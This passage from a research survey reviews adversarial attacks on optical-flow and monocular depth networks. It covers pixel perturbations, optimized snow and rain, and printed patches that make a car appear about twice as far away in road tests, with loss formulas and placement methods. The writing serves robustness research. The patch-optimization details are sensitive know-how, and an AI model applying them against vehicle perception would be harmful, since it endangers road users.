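The first two columns of results use a separate perturbation for each of the two frames. For single image pairs, this usually worked better than adding one shared perturbation to both frames (3.76 px against 5.35 px for RAFT), as expected given the extra freedom. For universal perturbations, the shared version was slightly better on all five networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that sharing keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the small training batches. The shared version was also better when the target was the reversed flow, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from looking like a stationary structure, which could lead a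 network to predict zero motion.

To test transfer, they trained one shared perturbation per network on KITTI's training images and applied it to the test images for all five networks. RAFT's perturbation changed GMA's flow by 3.95 px, more than RAFT's own (3.52 px), but changed PWC-Net's by only 0.85 px and SpyNet's by only 0.46 px. Perturbations from the older networks transferred better to RAFT. FlowNet2's changed RAFT's flow by 2.88 px, and SpyNet's changed it by 1.87 px. On Sintel, a dataset rendered from an animated film, RAFT's flow changed by 6.8 to 8.4 px regardless of which network the perturbation came from, so an attacker who doesn't know the target is RAFT could optimize on an older network there and be nearly as effective.

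The same universal perturbations changed the flow more than the universal patches did on every network compared. On RAFT, the change was 3.52 px, against 0.76 px for the patch. To compare the budgets, Schmalfuss and colleagues estimated the patch's total color change as an equivalent ε. A 102-px disc covers about 1.75% of a KITTI frame, and they assumed an average color change of 3% to 30% inside it, which gives an ε between 0.004 and 0.04. PCFA's 0.005 is near the lower end, so the patch probably did not have the smaller budget. However, the patch had to work at any position and with small rotations, and it was trained with a cosine loss that performed poorly in PCFA's own tests. The comparison also leaves out FlowNetC, the only network that patches badly disrupt. The FlowNet2 patch came from the 2019 study that had scaled this network's input images incorrectly, which may have weakened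 the patch in this comparison.

### Whether the attacker needs the images

A year earlier, Schrodi and colleagues had steered flow networks toward chosen outputs with the Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method (I-FGSM), an attack from image classification. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each color value would bring the output closer to the target flow, then shifts every value by the same small amount in that direction. They limited the total change to any value to 0.02, or about 5 of 255 levels. In their examples, the networks' output came to resemble the flow of a different street scene and, after 100 steps, a flow field shaped like the number 42. On ten randomly chosen KITTI pairs, the attacked flow of Robust FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT was closer to the target than to the true flow.

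In Schmalfuss and colleagues' comparison, PCFA came closer to the zero-flow target than I-FGSM on all five networks and at every perturbation size. They attribute this to I-FGSM's step size, which is the permitted change divided by the number of steps, so the attack reaches its limit only at the end and has no steps left to improve the perturbation there. The comparison was not quite even, because I-FGSM obeys an L∞ bound while the study compared the attacks by L2 norm, and I-FGSM had 10 steps while PCFA had 20. At large perturbation sizes, I-FGSM changed the flow about as much as PCFA but did not bring it as close to zero. The study measures these two effects separately to expose such cases.

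Schrodi and colleagues optimized universal perturbations with I-FGSM, testing limits of up to half the color range. Small perturbations hardly reduced the networks' accuracy, and only large ones reduced it significantly. Schrodi and colleagues concluded that well-designed flow networks are robust to adversarial attacks as long as the attacker has no access to the image stream.

PCFA's results support part of this. Without the images, an attacker could remove only about a tenth of RAFT's estimated motion, but with them almost nine tenths. Forcing a particular flow field therefore seems to require the images. Even without them, though, an attacker can change the flow enough that "robust" is too strong a word. A universal perturbation with a root-mean-square change of 0.5% altered RAFT's flow on new KITTI images by 3.52 px on average, which is considerable compared with the network's ordinary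 error of 5.86 px on KITTI's training images. On Sintel it altered the flow by 8.44 px. The results disagree partly because Schrodi and colleagues report the error against the true flow, not the change in the estimated flow. Their five I-FGSM steps may also have produced weak perturbations.

Schrodi and colleagues also found exceptions themselves. Universal perturbations did more damage in dark, uniform areas such as shadows and when the camera moved fast. A faint added pattern can dominate where the image has little texture, and they acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this. The claim also treats seeing the images and altering them as one ability, but someone who could only add a fixed pattern to every frame, for example through the camera's software, would not need to see any of them.

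### Attacks on one object and on every pixel

Zero flow across a whole street scene is easy to notice. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, Talker and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacks only one category of object, such as vehicles or people, or a single instance of it. The objective corrupts the flow on the target and has a consistency term that penalizes changes to the flow everywhere else, so a check for implausible flow over the whole image would have less to detect. The term matters most when the attacker may alter pixels outside the target, because that also disturbs the flow of other objects. The paper also tests the effect on time to collision, which depends much more on the motion of one vehicle than on the average over the image.

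The opposite problem is an attack that misses some regions. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM, adds up the losses of all pixels and can improve the total while leaving some objects nearly unchanged. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, weight the loss of each pixel by how poorly its current estimate agrees with the target. For a targeted attack the weight is

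1 − cos(softmax(estimate), softmax(target)).

The softmax function turns the two components of a flow vector into positive numbers that sum to 1. Zero flow becomes (0.5, 0.5), so the cosine is defined even for the zero-flow target. An estimate of 8 px to the right becomes almost exactly (1, 0) and gets a weight of 0.29, while 1 px to the right gets 0.09. But by this formula, the weight depends only on the difference between the two components. A pixel that moves 8 px along both axes also becomes (0.5, 0.5) and gets a weight of zero, although its flow is 11 px from the target.

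The weighting helped in tests on RAFT. With no color value changed by more than 8/255, CosPGD brought more pixels close to zero flow on KITTI than PGD did. In one scene, a tree trunk that CosPGD erased from the flow field was still visible after 40 steps of PGD. On Sintel, the flow predicted under CosPGD was on average 1.55 px from the target. This does not show that CosPGD is stronger than PCFA, because changing every value by 8/255 corresponds to an ε of 0.031, about six times PCFA's usual budget.

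### Accuracy and robustness

Schmalfuss and colleagues also compared each network's benchmark error with its flow deviation under PCFA. RAFT and GMA were the most accurate and the least robust, SpyNet was the least accurate and the most robust, and FlowNet2 and PWC-Net were in between. The pattern was similar on KITTI and Sintel. The researchers inferred that flow networks face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

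Five networks are weak evidence for that, particularly because GMA extends RAFT and the five also differ in size and design. The accuracy figures are the official benchmark scores, which developers usually obtain after fine-tuning, but the attacked versions had not been fine-tuned on KITTI. The networks also rank differently under simulated snow and rain.

The choice of measure exaggerates the pattern as well. Once an attack has brought the flow close to zero, the deviation is roughly the length of the original vectors, so a network that estimates less motion looks more robust. Adding the deviation caused by a shared universal perturbation to the distance from zero that remains gives an estimate of the original length. For RAFT the sum is 32.05 px, close to the 32.37 px measured directly, but for SpyNet it is only 16.4 px. Erasing all motion would therefore give RAFT about twice SpyNet's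 deviation. The image-specific attack left about 28% of the estimated motion in SpyNet, 19% in PWC-Net, 14% in FlowNet2 and 12% in RAFT and GMA. Less accurate networks still tend to be more robust by this measure, but FlowNet2 is barely more robust than RAFT despite being much less accurate. Training one network on perturbed images would test for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness more directly, because the architecture would stay the same.

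These scores are now mostly of historical interest, since the newest of the five networks dates from 2021. In *FlowBench*, Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) tested 57 trained versions of flow networks on three datasets with nine attacks and 23 common image corruptions, such as noise and blur. They found that the methods with the best benchmark accuracy consistently lacked reliability. This shows that high accuracy has not come with robustness. It does not establish the stronger claim, implied by the word "trade-off", that greater accuracy makes a network less robust.

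Work on ordinary video suggests the same. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues, 2026) evaluated recent networks on 8,204 pairs of real frames. Among the models that beat RAFT on the standard benchmarks, those with better benchmark scores tended to do no better on real video, and sometimes did worse. *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* (Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss, 2025) compared 20 models on six datasets and found that generalization had declined in recent years. Models coped better with unfamiliar datasets if they processed the image at several scales and avoided attention, which combines information from distant parts of an image. Neither study tested attacks, so neither shows that the same design choices would help against PCFA.

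RAFT and GMA use recurrent updates, unlike the three older networks. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on RAFT's internal features to predict whether an approaching object would hit the camera, then optimized the object's texture to suppress that prediction. They ran RAFT with 1, 6 and 12 updates and found that recurrence improved its robustness to white-box attacks. This makes it less likely that recurrence caused the fragility seen in 2022, although optimizing a texture against a collision classifier is a different attack from making a small change to every pixel.

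## Adversarial snow, rain and fog against optical flow

Like PCFA, bad weather changes pixels all over the frame, but road cameras record weather and would never record PCFA's patterns. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) therefore builds an attack from simulated snowflakes, rain streaks, sparks and fog clouds. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) had tried the idea on three networks with snow alone. A falling flake is a real moving object, so an ideal flow network would estimate its motion and leave the rest of the flow field unchanged.

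### From a 3D particle to a pixel

The attack needs the depth of every pixel and the camera's position in both frames. Most of the experiments use Sintel, whose rendered scenes supply both. The program scatters a fixed number of particles (3,000 for the standard snow) through the 3D space that the camera sees. Each particle gets a position, a motion, a color, a transparency and a small, randomly rotated grayscale picture of a flake. The program shrinks the picture in proportion to the particle's depth and blurs it as an out-of-focus lens would.

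For a particle at position p with motion m, the image positions are

first frame: P(p + δ1)

second frame: P(T(p + δ1) + m + δ2).

P projects a 3D point onto the image, and T converts positions from the first camera's coordinates to the second's. The attacker can adjust the offsets δ1 and δ2, which start at zero. Because the flakes move in 3D, a flake falling a given distance crosses more pixels near the camera than far away, and the flakes shift correctly when the camera turns.

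A flake also has to disappear behind nearer objects. If d is the depth of the flake and D the depth of the scene at that pixel, the flake's visibility is

V = 1/(1 + e^(β(d − D))),

which is close to 1 in front of a surface and close to 0 behind it. A hard switch from 1 to 0 would look the same but has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so an optimizer could not tell whether moving a hidden flake forward would help. Schmalfuss and colleagues draw the images with β = 250 and compute the gradients with β = 30. A flake 0.05 units behind a wall is practically invisible with the first value and 18% visible with the second, which gives the optimizer a slope to follow.

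For rain, the program replaces each particle with a streak of 20 faint copies along its path. Snow, rain and sparks add their brightness to the image. Fog consists of 60 large, motionless clouds that partly cover what is behind them.

All these steps have to be differentiable because the attack works backward from the estimated flow, through the network and then the renderer, to compute how the flow would change if one flake moved slightly. The renderer therefore spreads each flake over neighboring pixels according to its exact position. Without this interpolation, moving a flake by a tenth of a pixel would usually leave the image unchanged.

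### What the attacker may change

The optimizer adjusts each particle's two offsets, its color and its transparency. The first offset moves the flake in both frames, while the second moves it only in the second frame and so alters its apparent path. The starting position, the motion and the picture of the flake stay fixed. The target is zero flow, and the loss is

average endpoint error to the target + (α/N)·Σ(‖δ1‖²/d1 + ‖δ2‖²/d2),

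where N is the number of particles, d1 and d2 are a particle's depths in the two frames, and α is 1,000. The standard snow falls 0.2 units between frames. If every flake were at depth 1 and its first offset were half that distance, the penalty would be 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, as much as 10 px of endpoint error. At depth 10 the same offset would cost only 1, because it moves a distant flake by fewer pixels. This is a soft limit, so a large displacement can still pay for itself if it changes the flow enough. In the example images the flakes barely move, and Schmalfuss and colleagues consider optimized snow indistinguishable from ordinary snow, though they did not test this with viewers.

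Moving the particles and recoloring them were about equally effective. On 115 pairs of Sintel frames, randomly placed gray particles changed RAFT's flow by 3.80 px. Optimizing only the positions raised the change to 8.27 px, optimizing only color and transparency raised it to 7.39 px, and optimizing all four properties raised it to 8.32 px. For SpyNet, however, the full attack reached only 7.78 px, while color and transparency alone reached 8.94 px. An attack with more freedom should never be weaker, so the optimizer evidently did not find the best solution. The likely reason is that the color-and-transparency runs used a learning rate 100 times higher. The main results come from the full attack at the lower rate, so they probably understate the worst case.

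Schmalfuss and colleagues concede that nobody can arrange real snowflakes. They present the attack as a test of how badly a network could fail in plausible weather, not as a threat to cars on the road. The attacker would also need the network's weights, and optimizing the snow for Sintel's test frames can take several days on an A100 data-center GPU.

### A partly reversed ranking

The table gives flow deviations on Sintel's training frames. PCFA uses its usual ε of 0.005, and both kinds of snow have 3,000 flakes. FlowFormer is the transformer-based network that resisted patches well.

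| Network | PCFA | Random snow | Adversarial snow | Difference between the two kinds of snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.77 px | 11.95 px | 16.83 px | 4.88 px |
| Robust FlowNetC | 13.82 px | 10.29 px | 16.28 px | 5.99 px |
| SpyNet | 7.83 px | 6.75 px | 9.94 px | 3.19 px |
| RAFT | 12.96 px | 5.03 px | 10.32 px | 5.29 px |
| GMA | 12.83 px | 4.14 px | 9.85 px | 5.71 px |
| FlowFormer | 14.68 px | 3.27 px | 7.10 px | 3.83 px |

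FlowFormer is the least robust of the six networks under PCFA and the most robust under adversarial snow. FlowNet2 is the second most robust under PCFA and the least robust in snow. The middle of the ranking changes less, and SpyNet's deviation in adversarial snow is still slightly below RAFT's. Comparing how much damage snow and PCFA do to a single network is not very informative, because the white flakes are plainly visible and PCFA's changes are not.

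Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute the reversal to the level of detail in the flow. RAFT and FlowFormer detect the motion of single particles, which appear as small round spots in their flow fields. FlowNet2, SpyNet and Robust FlowNetC spread the same motion over large areas of the background. On this account, resolving fine detail would help a method in snow but can leave it open to attacks that slightly perturb every pixel. The 2023 study supports this explanation with example flow fields, but does not take separate measurements on the flakes and between them.

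Robust FlowNetC's resistance to patches did not extend to weather. Its wide receptive field helps only if the surroundings are intact, and snow leaves hardly any area intact. With 3,000 flakes, a 1024 × 436 px Sintel frame has about one per 12 × 12 px, so a window 103 px wide would contain about 70 if all were visible. The lack of intact surroundings probably explains only part of the failure, because RAFT has a similarly wide receptive field and is less affected.

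RAFT, GMA, FlowFormer and Robust FlowNetC may also have benefited from familiarity with the scenes, since the versions tested had already been trained on Sintel. On KITTI, random snow still affected the newer networks less than the older ones, but FlowFormer was no longer the least affected. The snow changed RAFT's flow by 3.08 px, GMA's by 3.27 px and FlowFormer's by 4.21 px, compared with 5.49 px for SpyNet and 8.32 px for FlowNet2.

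### What optimization adds to ordinary snow

The reversed ranking comes mostly from the snow itself. Random snow already puts FlowNet2 last and FlowFormer first. Accurate networks handle random snow better, but optimization still adds 3 to 6 px to every network's deviation, and slightly more to RAFT's than to FlowNet2's. In relative terms, it roughly doubles the deviation of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer but raises that of the other three by only 41% to 58%.

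Adding more random snowflakes can disrupt optical-flow estimates as much as optimizing a smaller number of flakes. With 5,000 random flakes, RAFT's deviation was 9.81 px, close to the 10.32 px from 3,000 optimized flakes. FlowNet2's deviation was 23.42 px with the random flakes, far above the 16.83 px with optimized ones.

Random snow cannot steer the flow toward a chosen result. In their 2022 study, Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how far the predicted flow was from zero. With random snow, the distance was 12.25 px for GMA and 21.93 px for FlowNet2. Optimizing the snow reduced it to 4.42 px and 3.19 px, so both networks predicted a nearly motionless scene although the flakes were falling. Most of the reduction came from moving the flakes, since changing only their transparency left GMA at 11.98 px.

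The optimized snow transferred poorly between networks. Flakes optimized on SpyNet or FlowNet2 left GMA at 10.33 px and 10.67 px, respectively, only slightly more effective than random snow. Flakes optimized on other networks did not move SpyNet any closer to zero flow.

Results for rain were similar to those for snow. Random rain changed RAFT's flow by 3.50 px on all the Sintel frames, and optimized rain changed it by 9.53 px on the smaller set of 115 pairs. Optimized fog was by far the weakest attack, changing RAFT's flow by 0.92 px on the same 115 pairs. Random fog changed it by more, 3.59 px, on all the frames, so the smaller set must contain scenes in which fog has little effect. It is therefore unclear from these two numbers whether optimizing the fog helped.

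### Training with random snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues also retrained RAFT, starting from a model already trained on two synthetic datasets. They used frames from Sintel's "final" version, which includes effects such as motion blur, and added random snow to none, half or all of them. The test snow came from the same renderer but had different random positions.

With snow in half of these frames, the deviation fell from 4.19 to 0.91 px in random snow and from 9.93 to 3.76 px in adversarial snow optimized anew against each retrained network. The deviation therefore remains larger under attack than in random snow. The protection partly extended to adversarial rain (8.02 to 5.96 px) but not to fog (0.87 to 0.93 px), which looks quite different from snow.

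Accuracy on unaltered images improved slightly. The error on Sintel's test set fell from 1.642 to 1.589 px in the clean version and from 3.167 to 3.155 px in the final version. The share of badly wrong pixels on KITTI fell from 5.65% to 5.54%. These gains may be within the variation between training runs. Adding snow to every frame improved robustness only a little further and raised the error on Sintel's final version to 3.384 px.

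Unlike the five-network ranking under PCFA, this comparison keeps the architecture fixed. It shows that RAFT can become much more stable in snow without losing accuracy. The retraining also adds almost no computing time, unlike training on optimized perturbations. The experiment does not show whether the retrained RAFT resists PCFA, or whether it handles real snow better than rendered snow.

### RobustSpring and ordinary image corruptions

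*Distracting Downpour* tests an extreme case of a few weather effects. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how networks respond to 20 ordinary disturbances that are not optimized against any network, including color changes, blur, noise, compression and weather. It applies them to the 2,000 test frames of Spring, a high-resolution dataset rendered from an animated film. Sixteen of the disturbances are consistent over time, between the left and right cameras, or with the depth of the scene. For example, frost stays on the lens from frame to frame, and rain falls through the 3D scene. The rain and snow come from an extended version of the 2023 renderer.

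Oei and colleagues set each disturbance to a single strength, adjusted until a standard measure of structural similarity between the clean and altered images fell to about 0.7, or 0.2 for noise. Identical images have a similarity of 1. The benchmark's score is the flow deviation. The benchmark provides no corrupted training images, to discourage developers from training for the test.

The table lists several flow deviations, as well as the error against the true flow without an attack. GMFlow is a transformer-based network, and MS-RAFT+ and SEA-RAFT build on RAFT.

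| Network | Error without corruption | Mean deviation | Median deviation | Rain | Snow | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 px | 2.96 px | 1.20 px | 16.73 px | 8.54 px | 1.49 px |
| GMFlow | 0.94 px | 2.98 px | 1.92 px | 8.60 px | 3.60 px | 4.70 px |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 px | 3.62 px | 1.71 px | 19.99 px | 4.69 px | 5.70 px |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 px | 3.77 px | 2.14 px | 11.13 px | 7.92 px | 6.56 px |
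| GMA | 0.91 px | 4.03 px | 1.39 px | 33.00 px | 5.30 px | 2.81 px |
| SpyNet | 4.16 px | 4.29 px | 2.82 px | 18.20 px | 12.08 px | 2.22 px |
| RAFT | 1.48 px | 5.64 px | 2.60 px | 42.41 px | 7.16 px | 7.43 px |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 px | 7.01 px | 1.47 px | 63.71 px | 39.79 px | 1.33 px |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 px | 7.25 px | 2.77 px | 40.18 px | 39.73 px | 2.79 px |

Rain and snow do the most damage overall, while changes in brightness and saturation have little effect on most networks. Schrodi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that flow networks are robust to most common image corruptions. RobustSpring's results don't rule this out, but the exceptions include weather that cars are likely to encounter.

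The results for noise and weather also reproduce both earlier rankings. FlowNet2 is the most stable network in Gaussian noise and the least stable in rain, while FlowFormer is sensitive to noise but comparatively stable in weather. Like PCFA, noise changes pixels everywhere, independently of the objects in the scene. Averaging over the 20 disturbances hides this split, because rain and snow account for about three quarters of FlowNet2's mean. Ranking by the median, which ignores such extremes, moves FlowNet2 from eighth place to third. Oei and colleagues find a weak tendency for accurate networks to be more robust, which varies with the disturbance.

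They also checked whether the weather scores reflect only raindrops and snowflakes that a network has tracked correctly. Rain altered about 90% of the image's pixels, and excluding them changed the scores by at most 5%. Snow altered about 60%, and excluding those pixels lowered the scores by at most 25%. Most of the deviation therefore lies outside the particles, which supports the idea that their motion spreads into the background. It also shows that even accurate networks are affected to some extent.

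SEA-RAFT, published in 2024, has the best mean and median, but its lead may partly reflect its training. Oei and colleagues write that no model had been fine-tuned on Spring, yet they list the tested version of SEA-RAFT as "Spring (M)". *FlyingDrones* (2026), a benchmark for flow estimation from drones, confirms that SEA-RAFT's developers offer a version trained on Spring. In snow, SEA-RAFT does worse than GMFlow, MS-RAFT+, GMA, FlowFormer and even the original RAFT.

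Features from large pretrained models have not solved the problem either. *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (Chanda and Kumar, 2026) combines a trained matching network with frozen features from Depth Anything V2 and the general-purpose image model DINOv2. After training on Spring, the model had a mean deviation of 3.33 px on RobustSpring, slightly worse than GMFlow's. Brightness changes altered its flow by only 0.31 px, but rain altered it by 13.03 px and snow by 8.94 px.

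It is still uncertain how far these scores apply to real video. Oei and colleagues compared their noise results with results on the noisiest 10% of KITTI's frames and found that the models ranked similarly, except for FlowFormer, but they made no such comparison for real rain or snow. In *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) added 24 simulated disturbances to recorded driving and first-person video and tested 33 versions of flow models. No version was best in every test, and fine-tuning on the same kind of video did not guarantee robustness. Spatter and heavy compression, which destroy local structure, did more harm than fog.

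RobustSpring also brightens both frames by the same amount, so they still match, but real lighting can change from one frame to the next. Reijalt and colleagues show a motionless scene with such a change, in which a small version of SEA-RAFT estimated motion and GMA estimated almost none. This is a single example, and that version of SEA-RAFT was not trained on Spring. Still, one would not have expected the error from RobustSpring's brightness test, where SEA-RAFT's deviation of 0.21 px was the lowest of the nine networks.

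## Printed patches that change a vehicle's estimated depth

A patch against optical flow disrupts the matching of two frames. A monocular depth network uses only one frame and estimates distance from learned cues, such as where an object meets the ground, so a patch against it has to override those cues. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, describe their attack as the first to fool depth estimation in real scenes. Their printed squares change the estimated depth of little more than the squares themselves. Later attacks put the patch on a car and try to change the estimated depth of the whole car.

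### Patches with a chosen depth

Yamanaka and colleagues pick a target depth and adjust the patch to minimize

Σ |target depth − estimated depth|,

summed over the pixels that the patch covers. Two smaller terms favor printable colors and smooth patterns, which survive printing and photographing better. The targets were 3 m and 150 m, so a patch should look very near or very far wherever it really is.

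During training, the patch was pasted into KITTI images at random sizes and places, with rotations of up to 20°, small changes in brightness and contrast, and added noise. Each corner was also shifted by up to a tenth of the patch's side to imitate an oblique view.

The attack worked well on a network by Guo and colleagues, which was trained to imitate a stereo method. The network estimated roughly the target depth for pasted patches, and a printed patch still worked when tilted by 15°. The attack was less effective on a network by Lee and colleagues, which was trained on measured depths. A printed patch with a target depth of 150 m had almost no effect near the bottom of the image, but the same patch produced an estimate closer to the target near the top. Yamanaka and colleagues link this to the network's tendency to estimate small depths low in the image, which is the same regularity as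 the ground-contact cue. They show example images but give no error figures, so it is unclear how much printing weakened the effect.

They also mapped the region that a patch can affect. For each pixel of the depth map, they summed the derivatives of its estimated depth with respect to all the input values under the patch, then took the absolute value of the sum. The resulting map depends on the network, the image and the patch's position, but not on the patch's pattern. For Guo and colleagues' network, it matched the area where real patches changed the estimated depth, which was the patch and its immediate surroundings.

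A patch may be able to affect depth estimates farther away than the map shows. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in the map's sum, so it shows the response to a slight, uniform brightening of the patch area, and a patterned change could have a wider effect. The patches were also optimized only to change the estimated depth of their own area.

### Placing and disguising a patch on a car

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, instead ask for a change over the whole vehicle. Their depth loss is the average of

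(1/estimated depth)²

over all the pixels of the car, so the attack pushes the car as far away as possible. Moving a car from 7 m to 14 m removes three quarters of the loss.

The car is cut out of a photograph and pasted into random KITTI scenes with varying size, rotation, brightness and color saturation. Its size determines its vertical position. If the camera is at height h and the car has height H, a car that appears s pixels tall touches the road s·h/H pixels below the horizon. With a camera at 1.65 m and a car 1.5 m high, a 100-px car belongs 110 px below the horizon. At a focal length of 720 px, both its size and its ground contact correspond to a distance of 10.8 m, so the patch has to change the estimated depth despite two correct cues.

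The attack also searches for the best place on the car. As with the visibility of the simulated snowflakes, a hard switch from 1 to 0 at the patch's edge would give the optimizer no slope to follow, so Cheng and colleagues use a soft mask. For a patch with its top, bottom, left and right edges at t, b, l and r, the mask value at row i and column j is

¼·[1 − tanh(i − t)·tanh(i − b)]·[1 − tanh(j − l)·tanh(j − r)].

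The mask value is close to 1 well inside the patch, ½ on an edge and about 0.02 two pixels beyond it. The patch starts out covering the whole car, and a penalty on the sum of its width and height shrinks it. At each step, only the edge with the largest gradient moves, and they all stop once the patch has shrunk to a set share of the car's rear, usually one ninth.

A third part of the loss makes the patch look like rust or dirt through style transfer, which gives one picture the texture of another. An image-recognition network processes the patch and a photograph of the desired texture, and the style term compares which of the network's features tend to occur together in each image, regardless of their location. Other terms keep the patch close to its starting picture, smooth it, and limit color changes to those plausible in a photograph.

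A better disguise makes the attack much weaker. In their supplement, Cheng and colleagues report results for Monodepth2, a self-supervised depth model. At the usual weight for style, the depth error was 7.69 m and the patch's structural similarity to the texture photograph was 0.575. At ten times that weight, the similarity rose to 0.924 but the error fell to 1.44 m. At a tenth of the usual weight, the error was 11.09 m and the similarity only 0.108. Cheng and colleagues did not ask viewers whether the patches looked suspicious and refer instead to earlier studies of style transfer.

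### Errors in edited images and on the road

The main digital test used 100 KITTI scenes with the car pasted 7 m in front of the camera, a distance chosen because it is roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. A patch covering one ninth of the car's rear changed its average estimated depth by 6.31 to 16.84 m, depending on which of three self-supervised models was attacked. The largest change, on Monodepth2, would make a car at 7 m appear to be about 24 m away.

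A patch optimized for one vehicle also changes the estimated depth of others. One optimized for a black SUV changed Monodepth2's estimate by 12.84 m on that car, 7.89 m on a blue sedan and 9.66 m on a gray truck. The weakest combination, the sedan's patch applied to the truck, still changed the estimate by 5.37 m.

The depth error stayed above 3 m when the car was 7 to 35 m from the camera and up to 1 m to either side of the lane center, and it grew as the car came closer. A 3 m error is serious at 7 m but less than a tenth of the distance at 35 m. Varying the car's appearance and size during training raised the error by about 41%.

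For the road test, Cheng and colleagues printed a patch optimized on Monodepth2 and stuck it on the back of a 2016 BMW X1. A second car followed at 7 to 10 m with an iPhone 11 as its camera. They drove three routes with different light, turns and backgrounds, once each with and without the patch, and evaluated five frames per second. They measured errors against the true distance, calculated from the car's known height and its height in the image, rather than against the unattacked estimate.

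The patch raised the average depth error from 0.64 m to 7.77 m. By route, the error rose from 0.52 to 6.73 m, from 0.77 to 8.92 m and from 0.62 to 7.68 m. At this following distance, an error of nearly 8 m means the car appears about twice as far away as it is. The car also disappeared from most of the 3D detections computed from the depth map.

This is much better evidence than a few photographs. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a paper on attacks through damaged lenses, still cites the result as an error above 6 m in real driving video. But the result comes from one patched car, one camera and one network, whose weights the attackers had. The 1,278 frames with the patch come from about four minutes of driving, and neighboring frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 1,278 independent tests.

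The road test also did not include a drive with an ordinary sticker. The digital tests suggest that such a sticker would have little effect. At the highest style weight, the patch was almost identical to the texture photograph (a similarity of 0.993) and changed the estimated depth by only 0.65 m.

### How a small patch can move a whole car

In the main test on Monodepth2, the estimated depth changed by at least 10 m on 65% of the car's pixels, although the patch covered only about 11%. Even if that 65% includes every covered pixel, about 60% of the uncovered pixels also changed by that much. The patch therefore affected depth estimates beyond the area it covered, at least in edited images.

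The estimated depth at one pixel depends on a wide area around it, called the receptive field. Plain paint on a car's trunk, for example, looks the same at 10 m as at 15 m, so the network has to infer its distance from something nearby, such as the car's outline or the place where the car meets the road. A printed patch within the receptive field can therefore change the estimated depth of paint it doesn't cover.

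Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth missed a fridge pasted into an image until they added a shadow. This shows that a local cue can affect the depth estimated for a whole object, even without an adversarial pattern. An optimized patch could work similarly, by supplying a strong local signal that the network applies to the rest of the object.

Whether an attack uses the patch's influence on the rest of the car depends on its loss. Cheng and colleagues compared a loss over the patch alone with one over the whole car, using the same region and patch size. The error was 8.47 m with the patch-only loss and 14.95 m with the whole-car loss, and the share of pixels that changed by at least 10 m rose from 23% to 52%. Optimizing the patch's position as well raised the error to 16.84 m. With the patch-only loss, optimizing the position weakened the attack, reducing the error to 6.38 m, because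 that loss does not include the rest of the car.

It is not known which cue the patch corrupts. Cheng and colleagues divided the car's rear into nine equal regions and tested a patch fixed in each. The fifth region, which is the center if they numbered the regions row by row, gave the largest error on all three networks. On Monodepth2 the error there was 14.95 m, compared with 7.74 m for the middle of the bottom row and 3.23 to 5.36 m for the corners. This is unexpected because networks trained on KITTI depend so much on the car's lower edge.

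A central patch is close to every part of the car, so the reach of the receptive field seems to explain the patch's effect better than a forged ground contact does. This is still conjecture, but it could be tested by moving or removing the shadow and ground contact of a patched car, as van Dijk and de Croon did with unpatched cars, and checking whether the patch still works.

### Attempts to affect the whole object

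*APARATE* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch meant to extend the effect to the entire object. During training, an object detector finds cars or pedestrians in each image, and the program places the patch at the center of each one. This adapts the patch to objects of different sizes and at different distances. The detector is not needed once the patch is finished.

The depth loss is L1² + L2, where L1 measures error on the pixels under the patch and L2 measures error on the object's other pixels. Squaring L1 is meant to shift the optimization toward the uncovered pixels. The slope of x² is 2x, which is smaller than the slope of x when x is below 0.5, so once the covered pixels are fairly close to their target, improving them further lowers the loss less than the same improvement elsewhere. Guesmi and colleagues report a mean error of over 14 m and an effect on up to 99%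 of the target region, with patches inserted digitally into test images.

A follow-up, *SSAP* by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2024), uses the same loss and adds a transformer-based network. It criticizes Cheng and colleagues for training their patch at one fixed distance and says the patch affects only the area it covers. Both criticisms conflict with the 2022 paper, in which the car's size varied during training and most of the changed pixels lay outside the patch.

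*SAAM* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, is for indoor scenes. It starts from a natural image such as a painting and limits how much each color value may change, so that the result can hang on a wall as a picture. The text gives the limit as 0.3 of the color range (about 77 of 255 brightness levels), but the table of settings gives 0.03 (about 8). The discrepancy matters because the patch's main claimed advantage is its natural look. The reported structural similarity to the original picture is 0.91 for a patch covering 1% of the image.

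Guesmi and colleagues report that SAAM causes a mean depth error of almost 60% and affects 99% of the region. Their formulas average both values over the pixels of the patch itself, so the 99% means that the estimated depth changed across nearly all of the patch. It doesn't measure changes in the uncovered part of an object. The error isn't divided by the original depth and appears to be a change on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.6 would be 60% of the scale, not 60% of the distance. All the figures come from patches pasted into images. A patch of random noise changed the estimate by only 0.01, so the effect comes from the optimization.

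Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, again target cars. They optimize the patch's outline as well as its position, using slanted quadrilaterals, rectangles and circles. For the car's uncovered pixels, they replace the plain error x with its exponential, e^x. The slope of e^x is always greater than 2x, the slope of the squared error they use under the patch.

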